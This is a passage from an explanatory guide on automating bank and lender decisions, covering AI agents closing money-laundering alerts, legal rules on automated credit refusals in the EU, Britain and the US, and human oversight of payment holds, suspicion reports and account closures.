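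The analysts could make better use of the 8,000 hours by fully investigating 4,000 customers who scored just below the alert threshold, at two hours each. If one in 100 of those customers is suspicious, a team that recognised them all would find 40. On these figures, human approval is worthwhile only if the analysts catch at least 40 of the agent's 48 mistakes, which would require them to go back to the evidence in most cases.

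The strongest reason to keep human approval is that nobody outside the bank will report a wrongly closed alert. The bank also can't know that the error rate is 0.2% unless people have investigated a sample of closed cases from the original records. If investigators check 1,500 randomly chosen closures and find no mistakes, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.2%. At an hour each, that takes 1,500 of the 8,000 hours saved. But even if the true rate were 0.1%, the investigators would have a 78% chance of finding at least one mistake, and the bank would then need a larger sample to show that it was within its limit. If the investigators miss some mistakes, the bank will underestimate the error rate.

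A good result also goes out of date. Criminals can learn which explanations an agent accepts, and a supplier can update the underlying model overnight. Approving each case offers little protection against either change if analysts only read the notes, but someone who sees the closures every day might notice a sudden rise.

It is probably best to let agents close a few narrow kinds of alert on their own. The bank should define these by facts that ordinary software can verify, because an agent that misunderstands a case may be as confident that the case is low-risk as one that understands it. One example is a second alert about transactions that an analyst has already investigated, with no new activity since. The café's alert would not qualify, because assessing the café's explanation requires judgement and one of the searches failed.

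The bank can begin with a trial in which the agent recommends closures while analysts investigate the same alerts without seeing its recommendations. If the agent passes, the bank can let it close similar alerts and have people outside the investigation team check a random sample every week. The bank should repeat the trial after any major change to the model or its instructions. If the checks find a suspicious case that the agent closed, the bank should suspend automatic closure for that kind of alert, search the logs for the same error and reopen every case it affected.

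## Credit decisions and the rights of applicants

Even if a lender's tests show that its model makes fewer mistakes alone than with analysts checking it, the lender can't simply let the model refuse people. Some countries restrict automated refusals, and many entitle applicants to an explanation. In the European Union, a lender's duties depend partly on whether a person really took part in the decision. In the United States, the lender must give a refused applicant reasons whether a model or a person decided.

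### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank whose model refuses every loan scored above 15% clearly makes such decisions.

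The position was less clear for lenders that buy scores from a credit agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

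Article 22 applies to a decision that is solely automated and significantly affects a person. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's process was automated. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the German court had found, a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

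The CJEU wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The CJEU's ruling depends on how lenders use the score, and for that the CJEU relied on the German court's description (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain SCHUFA score, while another treats the score as one of ten considerations. The same score could be an automated decision at the first bank and merely evidence at the second. A credit agency can't tell from its own records how lenders use its scores, so it needs to ask them.

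A bank that calculates its own scores doesn't create the same gap, since it can explain both the score and the refusal. But the CJEU's broad definition of a decision makes it risky for such a bank to argue that its score is only preparation for the decision.

### The exceptions

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a lender can breach it even if no applicant objects. A lender may decide automatically only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Applicants then have the right to ask for a person to intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

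Lenders will often look first to the contract exception, but they have to show that automation is necessary. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, firms should consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The lender in an earlier example needs only seven analysts to decide its 400 applications a day without a model, so it would find necessity harder to prove than a lender with 40,000 a day. Consent is also a doubtful basis if the only alternative is no loan, because consent must be freely given under the GDPR.

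In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would settle the argument in the smaller lender's favour. The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act are separate from this proposal and did not change Article 22, so a lender should check the wording in force when it designs its process.

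An automated decision can't use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A lender could breach this rule by accident. An analyst considered the plasterer's broken wrist as part of her individual case, but if the lender then added "recent injury" to its model as a variable, its automatic refusals would depend on health data.

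### When an analyst only signs the refusal

Under the 2018 guidelines, a lender can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an analyst sign every refusal. The analyst needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the lender draws strongly on a score bought from a credit agency, then under the SCHUFA ruling the agency has already made an automated decision before the analyst reviews the case.

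The CJEU did not say what percentage of refusals would show that a lender draws strongly on a score. Analysts who rarely reverse a refusal may still be reviewing the files properly, and a lender could show this by planting test cases among the files.

A lender might do better to admit that the model decides, provided a legal exception allows automated decisions. Suppose the model refuses 40 people a day. An analyst who spends eight minutes on each file needs 5 hours and 20 minutes to sign them all. If one in ten refused applicants contests the decision, the analyst could instead spend an hour on each of those four cases. This would take less time and give those applicants a much better review.

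The weakness of this arrangement is that the other 36 get no review. The refusal letter should therefore explain in a sentence or two how to request one, and the lender should have analysts check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

### What the applicant can ask to know

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found, through an automated assessment, that she could not afford it. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

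An expert for the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

The CJEU preferred an explanation that an ordinary person could use. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, however complicated the system is. The court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it might be enough to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result. If the profile that led to CK's refusal differed from the one the agency showed her, the agency also had to explain the difference.

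A company can't refuse to explain merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. CK could not have discovered from a clear paragraph that the agency had described the wrong calculation, but an authority with access to the system could have found the error. A lender should therefore keep the input data, model version and score for each refusal so that it can reproduce the result if an authority asks.

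For ordinary consumer loans, EU countries also had to apply a revised Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an analyst makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for an explanation, give their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. Genuine human review may take a loan decision outside Article 22, but the borrower still has these rights.

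### The AI Act's duties start in December 2027

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this classification has been a significant concern for financial firms because existing law already regulates their models strictly.

In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on how to classify systems as high-risk under the EU AI Act, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, human involvement does not change a system's classification under the draft. A model that only advises an analyst can therefore be high-risk, even if the analyst's review is thorough enough that Article 22 of the GDPR does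 not apply.

The main duties on human oversight fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own lending model is usually both.

| Article of the AI Act | Who must act | What it requires for a lending model |
|---|---|---|
| 14: human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it |
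| 26: use of the system | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the lender is using it |
| 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployer | Before first use, describe how and how often the lender will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what the lender will do if harm occurs |

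Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). A lender would find it hard to show this for an analyst who is not allowed to reverse a refusal, or who has 40 seconds for each file. The impact assessment, too, needs to describe the oversight that will actually take place.

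The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but made the impact assessment easier by letting lenders refer to, or reuse parts of, the data protection assessment they already carry out under the GDPR.

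The new regulation also clarifies that a model put into service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless the lender significantly changes its design after that date. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a significant design change. A cautious lender would plan to comply from the start, because otherwise a needed improvement to the model could trigger all the duties at once.

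Since 27 July 2026, the AI Act has allowed lenders to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. The lender must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it when the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Lenders can therefore lawfully check whether their models treat ethnic groups differently, but this provision does not require them to.

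### Britain allows automatic refusals with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. An analyst's signature on a credit score is therefore no more likely to count as meaningful involvement in Britain than in the EU.

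In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes how Britain moved from banning automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. A British lender can generally let its model refuse a loan without proving that automation is necessary for the contract, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. Strict limits remain on automated decisions that use sensitive data.

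The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. On 31 March, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on updated guidance. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026) adds that a new legal regime for handling data protection complaints began on 19 June.

The practical difference is smaller than the change of principle suggests. Lenders using the contract exception in France and lenders using the new rules in Britain both need analysts who can reopen a refusal. The British lenders mainly avoid having to argue that the automated decision is necessary for the contract.

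### American lenders must give specific reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, don't prohibit a model from refusing a loan, but Regulation B requires the lender to notify the applicant, usually within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must include specific reasons for the refusal or instructions for requesting them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal policy. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

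The commentary ties the reasons to the part of the process that led to the refusal.

| How the refusal happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was too low to pass | Factors the model scored |
| The applicant passed the score but an analyst refused | Factors the analyst considered |
| The score fell in the band between approval and refusal, and an analyst refused | Both the model and the analyst |
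| An automatic rule applied, for example because of a past bankruptcy | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

A lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it would look strange. If the age of an applicant's car was a main reason for a low score, the notice has to mention it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. This requirement could discourage lenders from using variables they would be embarrassed to explain.

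Regulation B does not treat a reduced offer as a refusal if the applicant accepts it, for example when a bank offers $5,000 instead of the $8,000 requested.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in circulars published in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by citing its model's complexity. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in force before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance doesn't remove it.

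### Disparate impact and the 2026 change

Specific reasons help applicants spot mistakes in their own cases, but they don't reveal whether a model harms a whole group. Lawyers call it "disparate impact" when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not the lender intended it.

The CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) says this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulation has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special purpose credit programmes, which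 lenders use to help disadvantaged groups, but it did not rewrite the duty to give reasons.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and lenders still have reason to test for unintentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. States also have their own laws, as a Massachusetts case shows.

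### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The settlement took the place of a court order, so no court ruled on the allegations.

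Earnest had used a three-stage algorithmic process since 2014, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). "Knockout rules" rejected some applicants early in the process. The state alleged that one of these rules automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

The state also objected to a variable called the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Suppose a model adds a quarter of a point to an applicant's risk score for each percentage point of that rate. A graduate of a college with a 12% default rate would score two points higher than an otherwise identical graduate of a college with a 4% rate. With a refusal threshold of 15%, the first could be refused with a score of 16%, while the second, with 14%, goes to an analyst. If Black and Hispanic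 applicants are more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates, the variable raises their scores on average, even though the model has no data on race.

Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* says the allegations covered manual underwriting as well as AI. Regulators alleged that both the models and the process for overriding them lacked appropriate oversight, according to the National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*. A lender that tests only its model could therefore miss discrimination in its analysts' decisions.

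In addition to a payment, the settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure for its models, including fair-lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) adds that Earnest must report regularly to the state on its compliance.

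The state relied on its own consumer protection law as well as the federal Act. If courts accept the CFPB's new reading, a similar case would lose some of its federal basis, but the state law would remain. The case gives other lenders a reason to test their knockout rules separately, because a fairness test on scored applicants doesn't cover people the lender rejected before scoring them.

### One refusal under EU and US rules

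Suppose a school cook asks to borrow 8,000 euros or dollars to replace her boiler. The model estimates a 17% chance that she will default, and the lender automatically refuses anyone above 15%. For simplicity, the model adds up separate contributions from each factor.

The Regulation B commentary accepts comparing an applicant with people who narrowly passed as one way to choose the reasons for a denial. Here, those people are the applicants who scored just below 15% and went to an analyst.

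| Factor | Points added to the cook's score | Average for people who narrowly passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Monthly debt repayments | 5.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Missed payments | 4.5 | 1.5 | +3.0 |
| Short time in current job | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Recent credit applications | 1.0 | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| Short credit history | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | 17.0 | 14.0 | +3.0 |

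Debt repayments added the most to her score, but they are also high for people who narrowly passed. Missed payments do more to explain why she failed, so the American lender should list them first, followed by debt repayments and time in her job. The commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, which could change the order. The lender should choose one method in advance and use it for everyone, so that staff can't pick whichever reasons sound best.

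The European lender can use the same calculation to explain what would have changed the result. Without the missed payments, the cook would have scored 12.5%, and an analyst would have considered her application. Cutting her debt repayments from €400 to €200 a month would have reduced her score to 14.5%, and an analyst would also have considered it. The lender shouldn't suggest in its letter that either change would have got her the loan.

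A machine-learning model is harder to explain because its factors interact. For example, missed payments might matter more for someone with high debts, so different methods of dividing the score between factors can give different answers. Developers should use counterfactual checks, like those for an AI agent's case notes, to confirm that the stated reasons affect the score. If a language model drafts the letter to the applicant, it should receive the calculated reasons, and software or an employee should check that the letter matches them.

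| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The score, the data it used and how different data would have changed the result | The principal factors that lowered her chances, in order |
| Analyst | A genuine review if she asks for one, with the authority to reverse the refusal | No general duty to review, but the analyst's own reasons if an analyst took part in the refusal |
| Lender | A valid exception under Article 22, notice that the decision is automated, an explanation and a way to contest it | A notice within 30 days, with specific reasons or instructions for requesting them |

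The cook replies that she missed the payments only because her old bank cancelled a standing order by mistake, and her card company has agreed to correct the record. In the EU, she can ask the lender to review the refusal. In the United States, she can dispute the error with the credit agency and apply again, but Regulation B doesn't entitle her to a review by a person.

With the corrected record, her score is 12.5%, which puts her in the review band. The analyst then finds that a car loan she took out last week has brought her repayments to 620 a month, and concludes that she can't afford another loan. The European lender now has to explain the analyst's decision as well as the new score. The American lender has to give reasons from both, so its notice should mention her existing debt repayments and the new car loan. If either lender sent the original explanation again, it would wrongly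 attribute the new refusal to missed payments.

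## Blocking payments, reporting suspicion and closing accounts

A lender that refuses the school cook a loan has to tell her why, but a bank that suspects a customer of money laundering is often not allowed to explain its decision. Who decides also depends on the response. Software can block a payment in a fraction of a second, but a person normally decides whether to report a customer to the authorities. From July 2027, banks in the EU will also need meaningful human intervention before an automated process closes an account.

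The table lists the main responses, starting with the easiest to undo.

| Response | Deadline | Who is responsible | What software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a payment | In Britain, at most until the end of the fourth business day after the order | Fraud duty manager | Start the hold and message the customer |
| Block a payment | In Britain, notice to the customer by the end of the next business day | Head of payments for the rule, fraud analyst for correcting mistakes | Block payments within set limits |
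| Report a suspicion | In the US, normally 30 days. In Britain, as soon as practicable. In the EU, promptly | Nominated officer or compliance officer | Gather evidence and draft the report |
| End the relationship | In Britain, 90 days' notice under newer contracts, with exceptions for crime | Head of the business line, with advice from compliance | Recommend closure |

A bank can't take back a suspicion report, but the customer can often keep using the account. Closing the account does more damage. Even if the bank reopens the café's account a month later, the staff will have missed their wages.

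### Delaying a payment

Delays are most useful against scams in which a criminal persuades the customer to send the money. Suppose a customer orders a £3,000 transfer on Monday morning to someone posing as her builder. A British bank would normally have to deliver the money by the end of Tuesday. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, it can wait until the end of Friday if, by the end of Tuesday, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It can do this only if it needs the extra time to contact her or someone else, such as the police. It must also tell her by the end of Tuesday that the payment is delayed, why, and anything she needs to do, unless telling her would be illegal.

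The regulations don't require a person to start the hold, so the model can do it. But the extra days are for enquiries, so a bank with nobody free to ring the customer would gain little from them. The rule doesn't help in the café case either, because the bank suspects the customer.

A longer delay stops more fraud but inconveniences a larger number of honest people. Suppose the bank holds 1,000 payments, of which 200 are frauds averaging £3,000. Its staff reach 80% of the customers by the end of the next business day and 95% by the end of the fourth. They recognise 80% of the frauds when they speak to the customer, and the bank releases any payment it hasn't resolved by the deadline. A deadline at the end of the next business day prevents 128 frauds, while one at the end of the fourth prevents 152.

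The longer delay stops 24 more frauds, worth £72,000, but makes 160 honest customers wait beyond the normal deadline. Leaving aside the cost of the calls, it is worthwhile only if it does those customers less than £450 of harm each on average. The bank should ring customers with urgent payments first, because someone whose deposit arrives late could lose a house, while a late birthday present does almost no harm.

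### Blocking a payment

When a bank blocks a payment, it refuses the payment instead of postponing it. For card payments, the model applies a rule that the head of payments has already chosen. When a bank refuses a payment order, Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require it to notify the customer by the end of the next business day. Where possible, the bank must also give its reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal.

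The harm from wrongly blocking a payment depends heavily on how long the block lasts. If the bank blocked every payment that the earlier card model flags, it would stop 1,998 honest payments a day. If 90% of the honest customers could release their payment within a minute by tapping a phone, only about 200 of those payments would stay blocked for longer. The bank would keep almost all of its protection against fraud, except where the thief also has the customer's phone.

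A bank has less discretion when it suspects money laundering. Under the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), it must not carry out a transaction it suspects of involving criminal proceeds until it has reported the suspicion and followed any instructions from the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives such reports. If the unit doesn't instruct it otherwise within three working days of the report, the bank may go ahead after assessing the risks. If the bank can't hold the transaction, or holding it would probably frustrate efforts to pursue the people who benefit, it must inform the unit immediately after the transaction.

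British banks ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed with a suspicious payment. The agency has seven working days to respond, and the bank can treat silence as consent. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days, which a court can extend. The café's payment to its coffee importer could be stuck for about six weeks even without an extension. Software can freeze the payment, but the bank needs a person to make the report and decide what to do when the waiting period ends.

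#### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The AI Act makes an exception for systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank can therefore use a fraud model to block payments without meeting the Act's requirements for human oversight and impact assessments of high-risk systems.

The exception applies only to the entry on credit scoring. A model that looks for stolen cards doesn't assess creditworthiness, so it would probably fall outside that entry even without the exception. The exception matters more for a model that checks loan applications for forged payslips. If the model only sends suspected forgeries to an investigator, the exception applies. If the lender adds the forgery score to its estimate of default, the combined system assesses creditworthiness, and relying on the exception would be risky.

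The exception doesn't cover money laundering, but a model that only monitors transactions for laundering isn't high-risk under this entry because it doesn't assess creditworthiness. The GDPR still applies to both kinds of system, including Article 22 if an automated block affects the customer seriously enough.

### Reporting a suspicion

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the online text of the American rule, requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they meet one of several tests. One test is that the transaction is unusual for the customer and the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the facts. A model can show that the café's cash deposits are unusual. Someone still has to find out whether a second branch explains them.

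The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after first detecting facts that may justify one. It can take another 30 if it hasn't identified a suspect. If a violation needs immediate attention, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

An alert does not necessarily start the 30 days, because American examiners' guidance distinguishes the moment a system highlights a transaction from the moment the bank's review gives it reason to suspect a crime. That distinction is less clear when an AI agent does the review. Suppose an agent finishes investigating the café on 1 March and concludes that the deposits are suspicious, but no analyst opens the file until 25 March. The bank has until 31 March if the period began with the agent's conclusion, or until 24 April if it began when the analyst opened the file. The rule doesn't mention agents, so a cautious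 bank would count from 1 March, when the facts were already in its records.

#### The British nominated officer

The American rule places the duty to report on the bank, while in Britain the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also places it on individuals. An employee who suspects laundering must tell the nominated officer (the reporting officer in the earlier examples). The officer must then report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable if the information leads them to know or suspect laundering, or gives them reasonable grounds to suspect it. An officer who fails to do so without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to five years.

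In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal set a low standard for suspicion, defining it as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. The officer therefore can't wait for a risk score above 50% before reporting.

A low standard and the threat of prison give officers good reason to report anything doubtful, and software that drafts reports makes this easier. Suppose a bank doubles its reports from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, and the number that help the police rises from 300 to 330. The share of useful reports falls from 30% to 16.5%, and the police have to read 1,000 more reports to find 30 more useful ones.

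Automation could also leave the officer uninformed. The officer's personal duty depends on information that a colleague passes on. If an agent closes an alert alone, no colleague does this, and the officer may never learn of the case. The bank would still be accountable for its monitoring. The officer should therefore approve the kinds of alert an agent may close, and see the results whenever people check a sample of those closures.

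#### Reports in the EU and decisions not to report

Under the European Union's regulation, the compliance officer sends the report, and the bank must protect that officer from retaliation. The bank must also answer questions from the financial intelligence unit within five working days, or in less than 24 hours in some urgent cases. An agent that can find every related transaction in minutes would be particularly useful for meeting these deadlines.

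The EU and the United States differ on what a bank must record when it decides not to report suspicious activity. From July 2027, EU banks will have to keep their assessment, the information they considered and the result for five years, whether or not they report. In October 2025, American regulators published FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, these clarify that banks don't have to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually be enough if they choose to record one.

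The American approach saves analysts' time, and banks had complained about growing paperwork. But without a record, nobody can look for missed cases later. When an agent investigates, its log already contains most of what a record needs, so an American bank should keep that log even though it doesn't have to write an explanation.

### Why the customer may not hear the reason

American banks can't reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other agencies on 2 September, explains that disclosure could warn suspects, make banks less willing to report and endanger the people who file reports.

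Banks can discuss the facts behind a report with the customer. An American bank could ask the café's owner where the cash came from, or say that a restriction may be related to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. FinCEN says that disclosing the underlying facts alone doesn't break confidentiality, even if a reasonable person could guess from them that the bank has filed a report. The agencies published the statement, which doesn't change any legal requirements, after banks and others asked how to communicate openly with customers during fraud investigations.

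The European Union's regulation is stricter. Banks can't tell a customer that they are assessing a transaction for a possible report, or that a money-laundering analysis "is being, or may be, carried out". A sentence that American banks can safely include in a letter could therefore break EU law. In Britain, a bank employee who tells a customer about a report can commit the crime of "tipping off" if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation.

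Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. If an agent confuses the café's owner with a convicted fraudster of the same name, the owner could easily clear this up, but nobody is allowed to tell her what the bank has assessed. The bank can reduce the problem by asking neutral questions early, for example about her date of birth and previous addresses. If she complains, someone who did not work on the case should review the whole file, because she can't point out an error in a document she isn't allowed to know about.

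If a bank explains every account closure except those where it has filed a report, customers who get no explanation can infer that the bank has reported them. The bank should use the same limited wording for all closures that involve suspected crime. It should also ensure that customer-facing chatbots can't access reports or investigation notes.

### Closing the account

Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a legal blog post, notes that American banks may file a report of suspicion without closing the account or taking any other action on it. Law enforcement sometimes asks a bank to keep an account open so that investigators can follow the money. The reporting officer therefore needs to judge whether there are grounds for suspicion, while the head of business banking, who decides on closure, needs to judge whether the bank can manage the risk of keeping the customer.

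In Britain, a bank that ends a payment account contract made since 28 April 2026 generally has to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation. Older contracts usually require two months' notice. There are exceptions for suspected serious crime, and a bank doesn't have to give an explanation if doing so would be illegal. In the United States, according to FinCEN's joint statement, rules finalised in 2026 stop three of the banking agencies from pushing banks to drop customers because of their political or religious views, or solely because they are in a lawful but unpopular business. The rules don't restrict banks' own decisions to close accounts.

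Closing accounts quickly can do a lot of harm. Suppose a bank has flagged 1,000 accounts, of which 300 belong to launderers who each move £2,000 a day. A five-day review would lead the bank to close 85% of the launderers' accounts and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones. In the last row below, the bank also holds large transfers during the review, which stops 90% of the criminal money.

| Approach | Honest accounts closed | Launderers' accounts left open | Criminal money moved in the five days |
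|---|---|---|---|
| Close all 1,000 at once | 700 | 0 | £0 |
| Review first, with no restrictions | 35 | 45 | £3 million |
| Review first, with large transfers held | 35 | 45 | £300,000 |

Immediate closure stops £3 million but wrongly closes 665 more accounts, or one for about every £4,500 stopped. Holding large transfers stops most of the money and avoids nearly all of those closures, but up to 700 honest customers may have to wait for a payment, and the bank needs legal grounds for each hold. The 45 launderers whom the reviewers miss could go on moving a combined £90,000 a day, so the bank has to keep monitoring the accounts it leaves open.

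### What Article 76 covers

Article 76(5) of the European Union's regulation allows banks to make automated decisions, including with AI, on three conditions. The systems may use only data the bank obtained through customer due diligence, which means checking who customers are, why they want the account and whether their transactions fit. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate. Customers must be able to get an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

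The requirement for human intervention covers fewer decisions than summaries sometimes suggest, but some of them are surprising.

| Automated decision | Does Article 76 require human intervention? |
|---|---|
| Accept or refuse a new customer | Yes |
| Keep or close an existing account | Yes |
| Carry out or refuse a one-off transfer for someone with no account | Yes |
| Increase or reduce the checks on a customer | Yes |
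| Hold or block an account holder's ordinary payment | No |
| Raise an alert for an analyst | No |
| Report a suspicion | No, but the compliance officer must send the report |

Surprisingly, the first row covers even the decision to *accept* a customer. An online bank that opens accounts in three minutes with no employee involved would have to change its process. The provision protects the financial system as well as the customer.

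The fourth row could create the most work. Suppose a bank with a million customers has a model that changes the level of checks for 2% of them each month. If an analyst spends five minutes on each of the 20,000 changes, the bank needs about 11 full-time analysts. Reviewing only a sample would be hard to defend, because the article applies to "any decision" of this kind. The bank could instead make the model less sensitive, so that small movements in a score don't change anyone's checks.

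Article 76 does not define "meaningful", so a bank may want to test its reviewers with seeded cases, as a lender might under Article 22.

The same article prohibits banks from using personal data processed under the regulation for commercial purposes, so a bank can't pass a money-laundering score to the team that sells loans. Under a related provision, banks in formal information-sharing partnerships may exchange AI-generated findings only if people adequately oversaw the AI. A bank also can't refuse or drop a customer based on another member's information without first assessing that information, since one bank's mistake could otherwise lead several others to refuse or drop the same customer.

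The regulation entered into force in 2024 but applies to EU banks only from 10 July 2027. Until then, they follow national laws based on an earlier directive, along with Article 22 of the GDPR.

### bunq v DNB and data-driven checks

One of those national laws, the Dutch anti-money-laundering act, requires banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of each customer relationship. The online bank bunq relied on data instead of questionnaires to do this. It gave customers a "regular user profile", monitored whether their transactions fitted it and asked more questions where necessary. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and supervisor, objected that this was not enough.

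On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal sided with bunq on this point. According to *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the tribunal found that the act does not prescribe how a bank carries out its checks. The bank's information must be good enough to assess the customer's risk, and the tribunal accepted that bunq's was. It also rejected the argument that bunq established the purpose only after the relationship had begun, because the later monitoring only tested whether the initial profile needed to change.

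The ruling is narrower than the general approval of AI it is sometimes taken for. A bank can choose its method, but the method has to produce the information the law requires. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) notes that the tribunal also found that bunq had breached its duties to investigate the source of customers' money, establish who ultimately owned companies and apply stricter checks to politically exposed persons. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* adds that bunq lacked adequate systems for identifying such people.

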